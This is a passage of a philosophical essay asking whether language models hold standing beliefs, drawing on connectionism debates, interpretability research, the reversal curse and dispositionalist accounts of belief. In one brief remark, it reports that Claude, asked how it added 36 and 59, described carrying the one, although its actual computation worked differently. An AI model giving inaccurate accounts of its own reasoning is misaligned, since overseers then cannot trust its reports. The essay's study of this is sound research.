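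It must also make sense to ask which belief led to an action. In one of their examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train home. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. He may have used only one of them, and there is supposed to be a fact about which one he used.

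Ramsey, Stich and Garon built a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions, and it learned to give a high output for the true ones, such as "Dogs have fur", and a low output for the false ones, such as "Fish have legs". The network used the same small set of hidden units and 68 connections to judge every proposition, and none of them belonged to a particular proposition. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs' fur, rather than some other stored information, caused a given output.

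They trained another network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs", and its weights ended up different throughout. On the everyday view, the two networks share the belief that dogs have fur, and the second has one additional belief. But the philosophers could find no feature of the weights that both networks shared and that a network without the belief would lack.

The argument about people depended on whether human memory works like that, which nobody knew. Stich later stressed that the argument applied only to certain sorts of connectionist models. Language models, by contrast, are known to be neural networks that store what they have learned in shared weights. Chalmers cites the paper as a classic discussion of whether systems like these have beliefs and desires.

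### Three replies

Andy Clark replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had described their network at the wrong level. Individual weights may mean nothing by themselves, but patterns of activation across the hidden units can form meaningful groups. In NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English, the patterns for vowels formed one cluster and those for consonants another. Clark's reply is a good defense of occurrent beliefs in networks, but these patterns are temporary, and a standing belief has to exist even while the network is doing something else.

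Paul Smolensky replied that a belief can be a mathematical property of all the weights together. Consider a hypothetical network with two weights that judges a proposition true if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Let one proposition have the inputs (1, 1) and another the inputs (1, −1). With weights of 3 and 1, the sums are 4 and 2, so the network judges both propositions true. If the weights change to 1 and 3, the sums become 4 and −2. The network still judges the first proposition true but no longer the second, even though both judgments depend on both weights.

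Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel (1994) answered the Clouseau argument with a counterexample, a network in which two pieces of information share the same connections but only one is causally active in a given case. A set of connections can therefore be active without everything stored in it being active, contrary to what Ramsey, Stich and Garon had assumed. Saidel had argued in his dissertation, *Folk Psychology, Learning, and Connectionism* (1993), that connectionism is the right model of the mind and that explaining behavior by beliefs and desires is still appropriate.

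Smolensky's reply seems to me the strongest on gaining and losing beliefs, and it is essentially how rank-one editing works.

The careful edit to the toy layer changed every value but only one answer. The layer doesn't meet the requirement that two believers share something internal, but people's brains may not meet it either. A dispositionalist would not impose this requirement, since two networks that treat "Dogs have fur" as true in all the same ways are alike in the respect that matters.

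### What individual neurons do

The 1990 network had four hidden units for 16 propositions, so it almost had to use every unit for nearly every proposition. Large language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and researchers can check whether these models mix information as thoroughly.

For several years, most researchers thought that individual neurons were the wrong unit for understanding a network. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a much longer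 list of cleaner features.

Opinion has since shifted back toward neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues for the claim in its title. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can trace a model's computations through about as few neurons as autoencoder features.

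*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest claim. It estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this view, most neurons that appear to detect a mixture of patterns started with one and expanded to neighboring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

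Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job. There is also contrary evidence from *NeuronScope* (2026), which observes that many neurons activate on several distinct kinds of text and offers a method for separating them. Even the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), says that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

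Tigges and colleagues also measured how many neurons matter at once. They used a model that sends each token to a few of its many "experts", which are separate groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In the 1990 network, by contrast, every judgment passed through the same four units.

But a small share of a large model is still a lot of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Those neurons handle grammar, style and topic as well as facts, so the count doesn't measure how many neurons store a single fact. It does mean that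 we shouldn't expect to see only one entry active when a model answers a question.

### From neurons to beliefs

Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, that would not show that individual neurons store beliefs. The neuron Cammarata describes as responding to the *Titanic* would presumably be active whether a text states that the ship sank in 1912, denies it, or describes an imagined arrival in New York. At best the neuron represents a concept, which is not yet a belief, as with "kill" and "humans" in Chalmers's example.

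*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the running total both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate the neuron look unrelated, but what it contributes is consistent. The neuron is plainly not the belief that John wrote the fourth Gospel, since it makes the same contribution for an unrelated fact about software.

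Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off to make a model get a fact wrong. This usually took many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

That result is a problem for both sides of the old debate. Ramsey, Stich and Garon were right that a network can store a fact without having a separate part for it. They concluded from this that nothing inside the network corresponds to that particular fact, but in language models a recognizable combination of neurons does. These combinations overlap, as sentences do when they share words. "John wrote the fourth Gospel" and "John the Ripper cracks passwords" are different sentences, but both contain "John", so deleting that word everywhere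 would damage both.

The comparison with sentences is limited because a list of active neurons has no obvious grammar, such as the word order that distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". If the neurons for "John", "Gospel" and "author" are all active, that alone doesn't establish that the model represents John as the author. A representationalist who wants to show that the stored belief has parts arranged like a sentence can't yet do so from the neuron studies.

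Losing a belief is also less clear-cut than it is in the 1990 argument. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous information, but most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that no longer gives the answer may still have what it needs to produce it, much as a person who can't recall a name may recognize it a minute later.

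A separable neuron is neither necessary nor sufficient for a separable belief. Facts in a model's weights are separate to the extent that someone can add, remove or use one without disturbing the others. By that measure, the fact about Pierre Curie's profession was fairly separate from facts about other scientists. It is harder to say whether it was connected to enough of its implications to count as a belief.

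## What a model already believes and what it is only ready to work out

Someone who believes that Pierre Curie was a physicist will agree at once that he was a scientist, that he was not a bridge, and that he was a physicist or a baker. It is less clear how much of this they believed before anyone asked. If believing something means believing everything that follows from it, people and models believe infinitely many things. If believing something requires having that specific claim stored, a model may believe only a small part of what it can correctly say.

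### Ready to believe

In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), Robert Audi distinguishes dispositional belief, his term for standing belief, from a mere disposition to believe. The latter is a readiness to form a belief that one does not yet have.

In the kind of case Audi has in mind, a woman telling a story in a noisy restaurant is too absorbed to notice that she is talking very loudly. If a friend asks whether she is talking loudly, she will realize that she is. Before the question, she was ready to believe it but didn't yet. She did already believe that the restaurant was in Chicago, although she wasn't thinking about that either. If the friend asked about that too, she would answer "yes" just as quickly, and the friend couldn't tell from her answers which belief was new.

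*Doxastic Dispositions* (Paterson 2018) argues that philosophers have misapplied the distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief, and that many of them credit people with too many beliefs as a result. But counting only what is stored would rule out tacit beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett's test for a tacit belief is whether the person can swiftly derive it from what they explicitly believe.

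Hartry Field and William Lycan both noted that how swiftly someone can work out a conclusion is a matter of degree. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether someone who believes there are eight planets also believes there are −i²e⁰√64 planets. The expression equals eight, because −i² and e⁰ both equal one. A mathematician might see this in two seconds, while someone who has forgotten most of their algebra might need ten minutes.

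Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that experiments can settle such questions. They count only stored representations as beliefs in the literal sense, and inference normally takes longer than recall. So if someone has stored "there are eight planets" but not "there are fewer than 127 planets", they should be slower to agree with the second sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that speed alone is not decisive, because remembering an old password may take longer than working out whether the universe contains more atoms than presidents named Bush.

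Researchers cannot use response time to tell whether a transformer that answers immediately recalled the answer or worked it out. A model with 96 layers runs all 96 whether it is recalling a capital or adding two numbers, so the next token takes about the same time either way. Working out an answer takes longer only if the model writes out intermediate steps. To separate recall from inference within a single pass, researchers have to control what the model learned and then test what it can infer from that.

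### Believing "p or q" for every q

The problem is extreme in Chalmers's account of standing attitudes. Chalmers says a complete log of an AI system's attitudes might be infinite, because a system that believes p arguably also has the standing belief that p or q, for every q. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France would then also believe that either Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese.

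Some theories of belief imply this. Robert Stalnaker represents what a person believes as a set of possible worlds, roughly all the ways things could be as far as that person is concerned. The person believes p if and only if p is true in all of them. If "Paris is the capital" is true in every one of those worlds, then "Paris is the capital or the moon is made of cheese" is too. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains that because the truths of mathematics hold in every possible world, anyone who believes one of them believes them all. Stalnaker knew this was a problem and spent years trying to solve it.

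A reader of Chalmers's paper objected on the forum LessWrong that his definition leaves out the amount and kind of computation needed to turn a standing attitude into an active one. Two networks might both answer "yes" when someone asks whether the capital of France is Paris or Rome. One looks up the capital and then applies a general procedure for "or", while the other has a separate stored answer to that question. Chalmers's log would be the same for both networks.

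If someone changed the stored capital to Lyon in both networks, the one that looks up the capital would answer "no" to "Paris or Rome?", while the other would still answer "yes". A list of beliefs that left out this difference between the networks would lead to a wrong prediction about one of them.

The same critic considered counting something as a standing belief only if activating it takes less than some fixed amount of computation. The critic wasn't keen on this repair and thought it would be simpler at that point to describe the network's circuits. But transformers have at least one cutoff that isn't arbitrary. A model could be said to believe, at least tacitly, whatever it can give as an answer in a single forward pass, without writing anything down first.

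This would remove most of the infinite list, because a model cannot process an endless or hopelessly complicated q in one pass. Users would also learn what the model can answer straight away, which they want to know. However, it would not separate the two networks above, since both answer in one pass. It would also credit a model with a standing belief about every sum it can do in one pass, such as that 36 plus 59 is 95, even if it had never come across that sum. The resulting notion describes what is quickly available, much like Dennett's swift derivability, rather than what the weights store.

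### Facts that work in only one direction

The best-known evidence that models store facts without some of their simplest consequences is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The training sentences always gave the name first for some facts and the description first for others. They then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

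When the question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest version of GPT-3 was right 50% of the time for facts with the name first and 96.7% for facts with the description first. When the question reversed the order, it was right 0% and 0.1% of the time, respectively, and it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

The effect also appeared with real people in GPT-4, which nobody had specially trained for the experiment. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

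The cause is fairly clear. Models learn by predicting the next token from earlier ones. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" changes the weights so that the model is more likely to predict her name after words about Cruise, but it does very little to make the model predict his name after hers.

Later work supports this explanation. Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, which largely removed the problem. Shen Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model to fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Given a line of a famous Chinese poem, it produced the following line 51.8% of the time and the preceding line 45.6% of the time. GPT-4o, a much stronger model overall, scored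 82.7% and 34.3%.

So the curse results from one way of training and isn't an unavoidable feature of storing facts in weights. People have a similar difficulty when they try to recite the alphabet backward. But the curse is still evidence about what these models had stored. "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "The film's director was Daphne Barrington" express the same proposition. If GPT-3 had stored that proposition in a form usable for any question, word order in training should have made little difference.

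The storage can't have been much like a map either, though some philosophers consider a map a better model of belief than a list of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moving a mountain north on a map automatically changes its distance from the coast and the direction a hiker must take from it to the oasis. Similarly, a map that has the mountain north of the river also has the river south of the mountain. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on a fact did not automatically give it the facts that follow in this way.

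### Questions that need two facts

Nikola Tesla died at 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. A model that has stored both facts may or may not be able to name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death. If it can write "Tesla died at 86" first, it only has to recall one fact at a time. If it must answer immediately, it has to find the age and use it to look up the element in the same forward pass.

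Ofir Press and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, tested GPT-3 on questions of this type. In about 40% of the cases where it stated both facts correctly, it failed to combine them, and larger versions had almost the same failure rate as smaller ones. The successes are hard to interpret because some web page may have mentioned the two ends of the chain together, in which case the model could have recalled a third fact instead of inferring the answer from the other two.

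To rule that out, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on invented facts that could not have appeared together anywhere else. When the two facts came from separate training documents, the models did no better than chance unless they could write out their reasoning. They succeeded without writing out their reasoning when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. The models could therefore make two-step inferences in a single pass, but had not learned the new facts in a way that allowed it.

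Newer models are much better at combining facts they already know without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent (No-CoT) Reasoning on Natural Facts*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions about such facts and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. On four-step questions, every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance.

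This means that, under the single-pass cutoff, two models can store the same facts but have different beliefs, which is awkward. GPT-4 presumably knew when Tesla died and what element 86 is about as well as Gemini 3 Pro does. But Gemini would have far more tacit beliefs under that cutoff, because it can do more with what it has stored before it has to produce a word. That may be the right result, since we also expect a quick person to have seen more of the consequences of what they know than a slow one.

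### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

The most direct comparison comes from Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*. They built sets of made-up facts, mostly using nonsense words so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. They either fine-tuned a model on the facts or put the whole set in its context window, then asked questions whose answers followed from the facts but were not among them. Some questions reversed a relation, so that a model told that one kind of creature is more dangerous than another had to infer that the second is less dangerous than the first. Others were syllogisms that required combining two general statements.

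Overall, the model drew these inferences more flexibly from its context than from its weights. On Berglund and colleagues' invented descriptions, it answered reversed questions correctly almost every time when the facts were in context, but almost never after ordinary fine-tuning. The model could still reverse a statement after fine-tuning, but it had not stored the facts in a form that this ability could use.

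Philosophers sometimes say that beliefs are inferentially promiscuous, meaning that a person can use any of them as a premise alongside almost any other. In these experiments, the model could use a sentence this way much more freely when it was in the context window than when the model had been trained on it. But a person who learned last year that her neighbor is a dentist can usually draw roughly the same conclusions from it as someone who heard it a minute ago, provided she remembers it.

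Lampinen and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a fact when it belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. And brief fine-tuning is a poor substitute for a model's original training, in which an important fact appears in thousands of texts, in many wordings and often in both directions. A model's belief that Paris is the capital of France is probably much better connected than anything it learned about nonsense creatures. The experiments show that weights can hold a fact in a nearly useless form, but they don't show that this is typical.

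### A table instead of a list

If a model can produce a fact in answer to one question but not another, it's unclear whether to put that fact on a list of its beliefs. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that a list is the wrong format. In their example, a man named Jack has a neighbor he rarely sees. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she lives in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't say. If we list this information among Jack's beliefs, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we leave it off, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither.

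Elga and Rayo instead describe a person's state of mind with an "access table". Each row pairs a situation that calls for information, called an elicitation condition, with the information available in that situation. For a model like GPT-4, part of the table might look like this. The first two rows follow Berglund and colleagues' example, and the others are what one would expect from the experiments with context and written reasoning.

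| Elicitation condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Asked who Tom Cruise's mother is | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother |
| Asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is | Nothing relevant |
| Asked who her son is, with the fact stated earlier in the prompt | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother |
| Asked who her son is, after writing a list of actors and their mothers | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, if Cruise is on the list |

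The last row is like looking up the name that goes with a telephone number in an ordinary phone book. The name is in the book, but the entries are ordered by name, so finding it could mean reading hundreds of pages. Elga and Rayo recall that hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books, which listed the same entries by number.

The table deliberately leaves open how the information gets there. Elga and Rayo borrow Rohit Parikh's analogy of a customer who wants a book quickly and doesn't care whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand. The table is therefore a good way to record what a model can do but a poor way to separate stored facts from derived ones, since either kind would fill a row equally well.

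A table can also be uninformative if its rows are too narrow. One with a separate row for every possible question would fit any system perfectly and explain nothing. Elga and Rayo say the conditions should be fine enough to account for as much behavior as possible, but coarse enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. "Asked for a parent" and "asked for a child" are about the right size because they apply to thousands of celebrities.

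Combining facts is harder to fit into the table. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo give each condition its own internally consistent set of probabilities. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes an objection to this by Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang. Suppose someone can see that one formula implies a second and the second implies a third. If both implications are available in the same condition, consistency requires that it also be available there that the first formula implies the third. But people often see both steps and miss the conclusion. Similarly, a model asked to answer immediately may know Tesla's age at death and the name of element 86, and still fail to say "radon".

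*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* offers a different explanation: the system runs out of time. It describes a simple machine that tries to turn one formula into another by applying a rule of logic. If it succeeds within a fixed period, it reports that the first implies the second. Otherwise it stops. Such a machine can get each of two short steps right and still fail on the longer inference that combines them, even though its beliefs aren't divided. A transformer that has to answer immediately is limited in the same way, by its number of layers rather than by time on a clock. But this limit can't be the whole explanation of the failures, because the models in Balesni and colleagues' experiments had enough layers to combine a new fact with an old one.

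### Belief as a pattern

Elga and Rayo suggest ascribing a belief when the table predicts enough of the behavior that people associate with that belief, an idea they take from Schwitzgebel. They do not think that having the information available in one row of the table is enough.

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel set out a version of dispositionalism in which each belief has a stereotype, a collection of things we expect of someone who has it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so if asked, go to the fridge when they want a beer, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. In his account, believing there is beer in the fridge just means fitting this pattern well enough, regardless of what the person has stored.

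This would mean that a model's beliefs are not in its weights or anywhere else in particular. The weights help produce the pattern, much as a person's brain helps make them punctual, but we don't expect to find punctuality in one part of the brain. It would also mean that models can have beliefs only to some extent. We don't know whether a language model ever feels surprise, so it may fit only the part of the stereotype that concerns what it says, does and infers.

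Schwitzgebel's main argument for this view is that people often fit a stereotype only partly. In his example, Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but the next morning he drives straight to it. It seems wrong to insist simply that he believed the bridge was closed or that he didn't. Schwitzgebel calls such cases in-between believing, and GPT-4's knowledge of the Cruise family would be another. Once we have described which questions the model can answer, there is nothing left to discover about whether it *really* believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother.

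Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there is a lot left to discover. In their view, Ben had stored the information about the bridge but failed to retrieve it in time. A person who can no longer recall an old friend's name but recognizes it on a list has also stored the name. Dispositionalists treat both cases as partial beliefs without distinguishing failures of storage from failures of access. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a similar complaint about Elga and Rayo's approach, calling it "just a restatement, and not an explanation, of the data".

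They also argue that the form of a representation affects behavior in a way that a list of dispositions can't explain. People sort cards faster and more accurately when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions pick out the same cards, and the obvious explanation is that the negative one is harder to think with. In the reversal curse, a more drastic case, GPT-3 acquired very different abilities from two sentences with the same meaning, and to understand why, we have to look at how it learned them.

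*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) revives an older objection that a belief does nothing by itself. Most people who believe that a cup contains hemlock will not drink from it, but Socrates did. Someone who believes it is 6:30 in the morning may jump out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on whether they have a train to catch. And many beliefs have no typical effects. Most people who believe that Napoleon died on St. Helena will never act on it, except perhaps to answer a quiz question, and even that depends on wanting to give the right answer.

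The objection matters especially for language models, since much of what they seem to believe is of the Napoleon kind. A user can also tell a model to play a character who gets every capital wrong. It will then answer "Lyon" for France, and presumably it could not reliably avoid the right answers if it had lost track of them. It is temporarily no longer disposed to say "Paris", but what it knows about France seems not to have changed. Schwitzgebel can reply that stereotypes hold only when other things are equal, and that playing a character is an obvious exception. Moore and Botterill think such exceptions are so common and varied that most beliefs have no stereotype.

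The critics are right that the pattern needs an explanation, and with models we can often find one. But their distinction between storage and access is hard to apply to GPT-4's one-way fact, because the evidence points both ways. The right question brings the information out of the weights, which suggests a failure of access. However, Berglund and colleagues found that the right name was no more likely than a random one, which suggests that a better search from the mother's side would find nothing. In a filing cabinet, the document is separate from the label on the drawer. GPT-4 may have stored just a route from Cruise to his mother, in which case the way of getting at the fact was part of what it stored.

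### How well one belief predicts sixteen answers

Experiments can measure how far models fit the kind of pattern that dispositionalists describe. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) did so for nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

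For every case, they asked the model 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely the thing was, either as a number or as a choice from a list. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, the model could be offered a bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth taking when

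p × r − (1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 1/(r + 1).

A bet that wins four points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 20%. A model should give the same answer whether it is offered this bet, told to screen if the probability is at least 20%, or told that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number, z, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief, and required that a higher z always make a "yes" more likely. For decisions, their formula was

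logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z/(1 − z)).

α and β describe how the model responds to one type of question and stay the same for every case. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, the model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" when z is 20%. It says "yes" 94% of the time when z is 50% and about 4% of the time when z is 5%. A larger β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" more abrupt.

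Smolin and Wilder tested whether a z estimated from some answers could predict others. They estimated z from the three likelihood questions to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one barely improved the predictions, which suggests that one degree of belief was enough.

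The weaker models also acted less consistently on their beliefs. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't described as a bet. This effect had almost disappeared in the strongest models. After Smolin and Wilder fitted the method to two of the three areas, it still made accurate predictions for the strongest models in the third. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

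This is good evidence that strong models have the kind of coherent patterns a dispositionalist would call beliefs, at least in decisions about a single yes-or-no question. A representationalist can accept all of it and still ask what inside the model produces z. Smolin and Wilder leave that question open and say that a skeptic could accept their results but still deny that the models believe anything.

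This is weaker evidence about *standing* beliefs. No model had stored the answer for a particular patient, just as the Othello model had not stored the position in a new game. Each model had general medical knowledge in its weights and was ready to form a judgment when it read the patient's profile. In Audi's terms, before reading the profile it had a disposition to believe that the patient was probably ill, or probably well, but not yet a belief.

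Smolin and Wilder also measured how far the weights settled that judgment in advance. For 30 cases in each area, they had two of the models reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. In most comparisons, about half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict those given after another, so the weights pushed the model toward a particular view of each patient. But they left it ready to reach a range of conclusions, and which one it reached depended partly on what it happened to write first.

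## How a stored fact becomes active, and when that amounts to a judgment

On the warehouse model of belief, recalling a fact means retrieving a copy from storage and using it. Researchers can check whether a language model does anything similar, because they can track its activations from layer to layer and change them partway through.

### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject and "is owned by" is the relation. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, keeping only those the model completed correctly.

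To find out when information reaches the last position, the researchers blocked attention for a few layers at a time. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

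By then, the vector at the subject's last token has changed a lot. Geva and colleagues converted it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model itself does only after the final layer, and looked at the top 50. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Most of this overlap came from the early feed-forward layers. Switching off ten consecutive ones reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

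When a prompt begins with the subject, as in "Beats Music is owned by", the position of "Music" has no access to the words that follow. The model therefore collects various associations with Beats Music at that position before it can use the rest of the prompt to select the relevant one.

Attention then picks one out. For 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose top-scoring token was the model's final answer. At the subject's position, that token had ranked only about 1,000th on average, out of some 50,000.

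Attention seems to store some of the facts as well as move them. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head (one of the parallel comparisons within a layer) whose weights linked the subject to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but that Qwen models rely more on attention. The sequence Geva and colleagues describe is therefore well supported for the models they tested, but other transformers may use feed-forward layers and attention differently.

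### Texas on the way to Austin

When a question depends on two facts, researchers can look for an intermediate step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it could have just learned that "Austin" tends to follow words like these.

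To find out, they trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognizable thing. They then traced which features influenced which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features together activated features that promote "Austin". A shortcut also led to "Austin" without the intermediate step, so both hypotheses were partly right.

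The tracing describes the imitation network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the result on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model answered with something that wasn't a capital.

They also swapped the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

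The swap is strong evidence because the prompt still said "Dallas", which people don't generally associate with Sacramento. The model must have applied what it had learned about state capitals to whichever state was represented at that point. Similar swaps worked with places that are not U.S. states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

However, this result comes from one well-chosen prompt, so it doesn't tell us how often models answer two-step questions this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes.

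The features that became active in the experiment stood for things like Texas and for words the model might say next, not for whole propositions. The model seems to have used the fact that Dallas is in Texas in the step from the Dallas features to the Texas features. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, overstates what became active when it describes the model as activating features for "Dallas is in Texas" and connecting them to a separate concept, "the capital of Texas is Austin".

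People may often do the same. Someone who hears the question might think "Texas" and then "Austin" without the sentence "Dallas is in Texas" coming to mind. They have relied on that belief, but only its result became active. The warehouse model leads us to expect the belief itself to become active.

Interpreting a short prompt in this way took a researcher a few hours in 2025. Two later papers revisit the Dallas question with automatically labeled features and show how much a simplified diagram leaves out. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists features for Dallas and Texas, but also one for "capital" in the financial sense and one that promotes the word "governor". *ADAG* (2026) reports groups of features with labels such as "Atlanta Georgia capital" and "Tallahassee Florida capital".

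*ADAG* also gives the model's most likely answers for each group, presumably after altering that group, since an unaltered model would give the same answers every time. For the groups labeled with the capitals of Georgia, New York and Florida, the probability of "Austin" stayed above 99%. For a group labeled "Austin Dallas capital", it was 2.6%. Much of what is active in a model while it answers a question seems to make almost no difference to the answer, though the labels are rough, and a group named after Tallahassee may do something more general.

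### What makes a state occurrent

So the representation of Texas was active, and the model used it. Whether it was *occurrent* depends on what that word means, and philosophers disagree about this.

Many philosophers use "occurrent" to mean conscious. Nobody knows whether Claude 3.5 Haiku is conscious of anything, so on this definition we can't say whether its representation of Texas was occurrent. The definition also gives an awkward result for people. If someone said "Austin" so fast that they never noticed thinking of Texas, they would have had no occurrent thought of Texas, even if thinking of Texas was how they got the answer.

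We would usually settle the matter with people by asking them, but this works badly with models. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found that one path estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Another common view is that an occurrent state is the manifestation of a disposition. Applied to a model, this view counts every activation as occurrent, because every activation manifests some disposition of the weights. The Texas features qualify, since the weights dispose the model to represent Texas when a prompt asks about the state containing Dallas. But the financial sense of "capital" also qualifies, since the weights dispose the model to activate it when processing that word.

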